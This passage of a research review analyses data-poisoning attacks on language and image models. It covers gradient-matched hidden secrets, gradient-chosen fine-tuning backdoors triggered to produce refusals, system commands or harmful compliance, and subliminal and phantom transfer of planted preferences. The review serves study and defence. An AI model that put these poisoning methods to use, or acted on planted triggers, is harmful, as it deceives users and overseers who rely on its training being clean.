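Gradient matching also works on text, and matched passages can affect language models that start from new random weights, as well as models ten times smaller than the surrogate. The evidence is weaker when researchers use gradients to choose among ready-made poisons, because choosing sets by scores computed on the victim seems to work no better than using scores from other models. None of these experiments measured poison–target alignment on a victim. The closest direct measurements come from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

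### Matched passages in pre-training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. Pre-training starts from random weights and adjusts them to predict billions of tokens of general text. The loss has the same form as a classifier's, with the next token in place of the label, so the matching objective can be used almost unchanged.

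Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used gradient matching to mark text datasets. They chose a secret, a prompt of random tokens paired with a random response, and used a trained surrogate model to find other passages whose parameter gradients have high cosine similarity with the secret's. They scattered these passages through the training text, which never contains the secret itself. If someone's model later gives the response to the prompt, the owner has evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

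Bouaziz and colleagues trained the victims from scratch, with different starting weights, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the text. In one test, they gave a 1.4-billion-parameter victim four secret prompts, each with a five-token response. The right tokens were among its most likely predictions so often that an unpoisoned model would have a probability of about $10^{-55}$ of doing as well. A probability that low requires more than half of the twenty tokens to be right. The victims did about as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

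Adding the secret to the training text worked best, as expected. Inserting pairs of tokens from the prompt and the response worked much less well than adding matched passages. On a model with 360 million parameters, the chance probability was as low as $10^{-4}$ for the pairs and $10^{-14}$ for the matched passages. Matched text therefore seems to do more than teach the victim that certain tokens go together.

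Bouaziz and colleagues also crafted poisons on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on victims of all three sizes. The poisons transferred between sizes. On the smallest victim, the chance probabilities were $8.13\times10^{-4}$ with poisons from the smallest surrogate, $2.48\times10^{-7}$ from the middle one and $3.37\times10^{-11}$ from the largest. These look like very different results, but each test had only four secrets with one-token responses. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a random token is among the top ten predictions with probability $p = 10/49{,}136$. The three figures are what the binomial formula gives for one, two and three correct responses out of four:

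$$4p \approx 8.1\times10^{-4}, \qquad 6p^2 \approx 2.5\times10^{-7}, \qquad 4p^3 \approx 3.4\times10^{-11}$$

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisons from bigger models are more effective on smaller ones. A difference of three secrets against one is too small to establish that, but the result does show that a surrogate ten times the victim's size can work.

The victims had new starting weights, so shared weights cannot explain this transfer. But the models shared a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a layer design and a source of training text, so they may well have learned similar relations between passages. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test other tokenizers, and they measured the victims' responses but not their gradients.

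Matched text also has an advantage over matched images because the method has no equivalent of the perturbation bound. The passages can therefore be gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of them. In the image experiments, attacks with looser bounds worked with cruder surrogates, so text that had to read naturally might transfer less well.

### The same idea on images, across two families

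*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) introduced an earlier, related method for images. It tested a change of architecture, which is a bigger change than one of model size. The secrets are ten images of random noise, each with a randomly chosen label, and the poisons make up 0.1% of ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 16. A secret image counts as a success if the victim ranks its chosen label among the ten likeliest out of a thousand, which happens 1% of the time by chance.

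When the surrogate and the victim were both DeiT-small transformers and used the same augmentation, the victim passed on 87.5% of the secret images. When the surrogate used simpler augmentation than the victim, the rate fell to 32.5%. Bouaziz and colleagues ran all their architecture tests with this mismatch. The table gives the range of rates for surrogates of three sizes from the victim's family, and the rate for one small surrogate from the other family.

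| Victim | Surrogates from the same family | Surrogate from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-medium | 47.5–60% | 10% |
| DeiT-small | 22.5–37.5% | 10% |
| DeiT-tiny | 10–12.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.5–37.5% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 30–62.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.5–55% | 10% |

The augmentation mismatch applies to both columns, so it cannot explain the gap between them. A rate of 10% means one secret image out of ten, and a network that had never seen the poisons would meet the success criterion on at least one about 10% of the time. Each figure averages four victims, but all four are tested on the same secret images. If networks tend to give noise the same few labels, a label that matches by chance on one victim will match on all four. The results are therefore compatible with no transfer between the families.

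In the first column, poisons from DeiT-tiny reached 12.5% on another DeiT-tiny but 52.5% on DeiT-medium, even though the attacker had matched gradients on the smaller network. Bouaziz and colleagues found that larger DeiTs were generally more sensitive to the poisons, while among ResNets the smaller ones were. Transfer evidently depends on how easily the victim learns from poisons as well as how similar it is to the surrogate.

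### Choosing poisons by their gradients

Attackers can also leave the examples as they are and use gradients to decide which ones to plant. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each poison pairs a prompt containing a trigger phrase with the unwanted response, so the method does not have to hide anything in the gradient. They tested three behaviours: refusing harmless requests, answering with a fixed system command, and agreeing to harmful requests. On LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisons they used, even though the trigger and the number of poisons for each behaviour stayed the same.

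One way to choose is TRAK, which estimates from gradients how much each training example influences a model's behaviour. It gives candidate $i$ the score

$$s_i = \bar g_{\text{adv}}^{\top}\,F^{-1}\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the candidate's gradient, compressed by a random projection, and $\bar g_{\text{adv}}$ is the average gradient for the unwanted response on prompts with the trigger. The matrix $F$ comes from the gradients of clean examples, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which those gradients are already large. With the identity in place of $F$ and the gradients' lengths divided out, the score is the poison–target alignment.

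Muhamed and colleagues computed TRAK scores separately on ten models, used each model's scores to choose a poison set, and fine-tuned all ten models on every set. For every victim and every behaviour, a set chosen with some other model's scores gave a lower loss on the unwanted response than the set chosen with the victim's own scores, so the victim's gradients were not the best guide to choosing poisons.

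They conclude that influence is specific to each model and that sets chosen this way do not transfer. The grid supports only the narrower claim that the victim's own gradients gave no detectable advantage. It compares one set from the victim with the best of nine others, so if all ten sources were equally good, the victim's own set would win only one time in ten. If the thirty comparisons were independent, it would lose all of them about 4% of the time. If the scores had captured something specific to each model, the victim's own set should have won more often than chance, not less often.

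A likelier explanation is that TRAK predicts poorly even on the model where it is computed. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each candidate alone and compared the results with the TRAK ranking. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for compliance. In a test with longer fine-tuning, they chose sets by the cosine between poison and adversarial gradients and kept the best of ten:

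| How the set was chosen | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine, best of ten | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| TRAK, best of ten | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| Random, best of ten | 29% | 35% | 37% |

Neither gradient score did better overall than ten random draws, whereas in the image experiments better matching on the surrogate usually raised success. All the candidates here already contain the trigger and the unwanted response, so their gradients may differ too little in direction for the cosine to separate them. Muhamed and colleagues also point out that the scores are computed at one set of weights, while fine-tuning lasts for many epochs.

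Each score in the table is also for a single example, but poisons interact. For refusal, four copies of the strongest single example had no effect, while a set of four that Muhamed and colleagues built by trial and error succeeded 76% of the time. As in the worked example, poisons can cancel each other's errors only if they differ.

But scoring whole sets did not solve the problem. Muhamed and colleagues adapted Geiping and colleagues' method to choose the set whose summed gradient had the highest cosine with the adversarial gradient. With shorter fine-tuning, this method reached 47% for the command, compared with an average of 39% for random sets, and it was not among the ten best gradient-based methods for either of the other behaviours. On a small model, a larger pool of candidates raised the best TRAK scores while attack success fell from 36% to 16%.

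### Are some poison sets strong on every model?

A poison set could still be strong or weak on many models for reasons that these scores don't capture. To test this, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 11 models on the same ten random sets and compared how the sets ranked on each model. For refusal, the rankings agreed moderately within the LLaMA family. For the command and compliance, the results were more mixed, and the rankings agreed more closely for some pairs from different families, such as Mistral and Qwen3, than for some pairs of LLaMA models.

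Ten sets are too few to say much about any one pair of models. A rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and with 55 pairs for each behaviour, two or three would pass that threshold by luck.

The behaviours differed more clearly when Muhamed and colleagues took sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and tested them on nine other models. They had chosen the sets without gradients, using a predictor that had learned from the results of earlier fine-tuning runs to estimate a set's strength from its text. They compared ten of these sets with ten random ones. For refusal and compliance, many of the chosen sets remained stronger than the average random set across the nine models. For the command, results varied much more from model to model.

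| Behaviour | Models on which the best chosen set beat the best random set |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 6 of 9 |
| Compliance | 6 of 9 |
| Command | 4 of 9 |

The counts alone are weak evidence, because a fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time. For refusal, the advantage was also small on every model except LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model the sets were chosen for. The loss of LLaMA-3.1-8B on the unwanted response was 0.260 with the best chosen set and 0.422 with the best random one. Differences between victim models were much larger. With the best chosen set, the loss was 0.220 on Mistral-7B and 2.007 on LLaMA-2-7B.

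One possible reason for the contrast is that chat models have all learned to refuse some requests and comply with others, so they may relate prompts to those behaviours in similar ways, whereas answering an ordinary question with a system command is probably new to most of them. Muhamed and colleagues found that the best poisons for refusal and for the command were different examples from the same pool. But they inferred transfer from behaviour alone, and testing this explanation would require measuring the gradients of the same poisons on several models.

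Selection can transfer well when it relies on a model's outputs and covers much more data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that picks pairs of better and worse answers according to how a teacher model's preferences shift when a prompt gives it a trait. Training on the 25,000 pairs chosen from 740,000 made several student models more sycophantic or more misaligned.

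### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher by training on data that the teacher generated but that are unrelated to the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher that loves cats writes only number sequences, and a student trained on them names the cat as its favourite animal. The teacher corresponds to the surrogate in a poisoning attack and the student to the victim, although nobody optimises the data.

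Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by shared starting weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, imitating the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $g$ be the gradient of the trait's loss at the shared weights, and suppose that the teacher acquires the trait by a small step $-\eta g$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients of the outputs on the unrelated data. The step changes the teacher's outputs there by $-\eta Jg$. A student that imitates the new outputs, with a squared-error loss and step size $\alpha$, moves by $-\alpha\eta J^{\top}Jg$. Its trait loss then changes by about

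$$-\alpha\eta\,(Jg)\cdot(Jg)\;\le\;0$$

A small imitation step cannot raise the trait loss, whatever the unrelated data are. If the student has different weights, with its own $J'$ and $g'$, the corresponding term is $-\alpha\eta\,(J'g')\cdot(Jg)$, which can have either sign. The student also learns other differences between the two models, which may lower or raise the trait loss.

Each entry of $Jg$ measures how similarly a model treats an unrelated input and the examples of the trait, in the sense of $K$ from the worked example. Two models with the same weights have identical lists of these similarities, which is enough in this calculation for the trait to pass between them. The trait can also pass between models with different weights if their lists are alike.

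Two experiments measured alignment on the student, both in small networks. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, against about 10% by chance. The cosine between the student's training gradient and the gradient for classifying digits averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps.

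Kitkana and Arora then removed the component of the training gradient along the digit gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. Accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. The procedure is nearly the same as the subtraction test for poisons in the previous section, and the result shows that a tiny alignment can matter if it persists. Weakening the alignment only early in training had much less effect, leaving accuracy at 49%.

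The other experiment, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), varied whether the starting weights were shared. When they were, the student's steps had a small but persistently positive component along the direction that improves the task, and accuracy reached 75%. When they were not, the component stayed near zero and accuracy was 9.5%. Alignment in this setting evidently depends on shared starting weights, which makes sense because random starting weights determine how the noise images and meaningless outputs relate to the digits.

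The conditions for transfer are less strict in language models. Tang and colleagues trained students on number sequences from teachers that favoured one animal, and compared the students with controls. In the table below, a run counts as transfer if the student was more likely to name the animal than any control was. The gain is the rise in that probability, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
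|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small models, and the last compares Pythia with OLMo. The effect is much weaker between different models but still present. This contradicts the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that transfer requires shared starting weights. Among OLMo models, students with different starting weights but the same pre-training text did at least as well as students with the same weights and different text. Tang and colleagues measured behaviour, not gradients, so similar gradients across models are only one possible explanation. Part of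 the signal may be simple, since sequences that kept only the teacher's number frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia.

Transfer between model families can also be strong when the data are ordinary language. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden prompt to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, had it answer everyday instructions, and filtered out visible references to the target. Students from several other families adopted the preference after training on the filtered answers of a Gemma-3 teacher. When asked for a favourite, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74%, while the same models trained on clean data never did.

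The attack also partly worked after another model paraphrased the text. Average success over four targets fell from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% on its smaller version. The signal therefore cannot depend entirely on the teacher's exact wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that during pre-training, models learn common associations between the target and subtle patterns of wording and framing. In the calculation above, such associations would make $Jg$ and $J'g'$ similar even if the models shared no weights.

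The strength of the attack also depended more on the share of poisoned examples than on their number. Poisoning 2,000 out of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. We would expect this if clean examples counteract the poisons, as they seem to do in the image attacks.

Still, Draganov and colleagues did not measure gradients, and whether a student belongs to the teacher's model family predicts their results poorly. Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the teacher's family, named Reagan only 6% of the time. Before fine-tuning each student, researchers could compute the adversarial gradient for naming Reagan, then measure its cosine similarity to the gradient of the poisoned answers and to the gradient of clean answers to the same prompts. If shared gradient similarity explains the transfer, the gap between the two cosines should be much larger on Qwen3-14B than on Gemma-4-12B.
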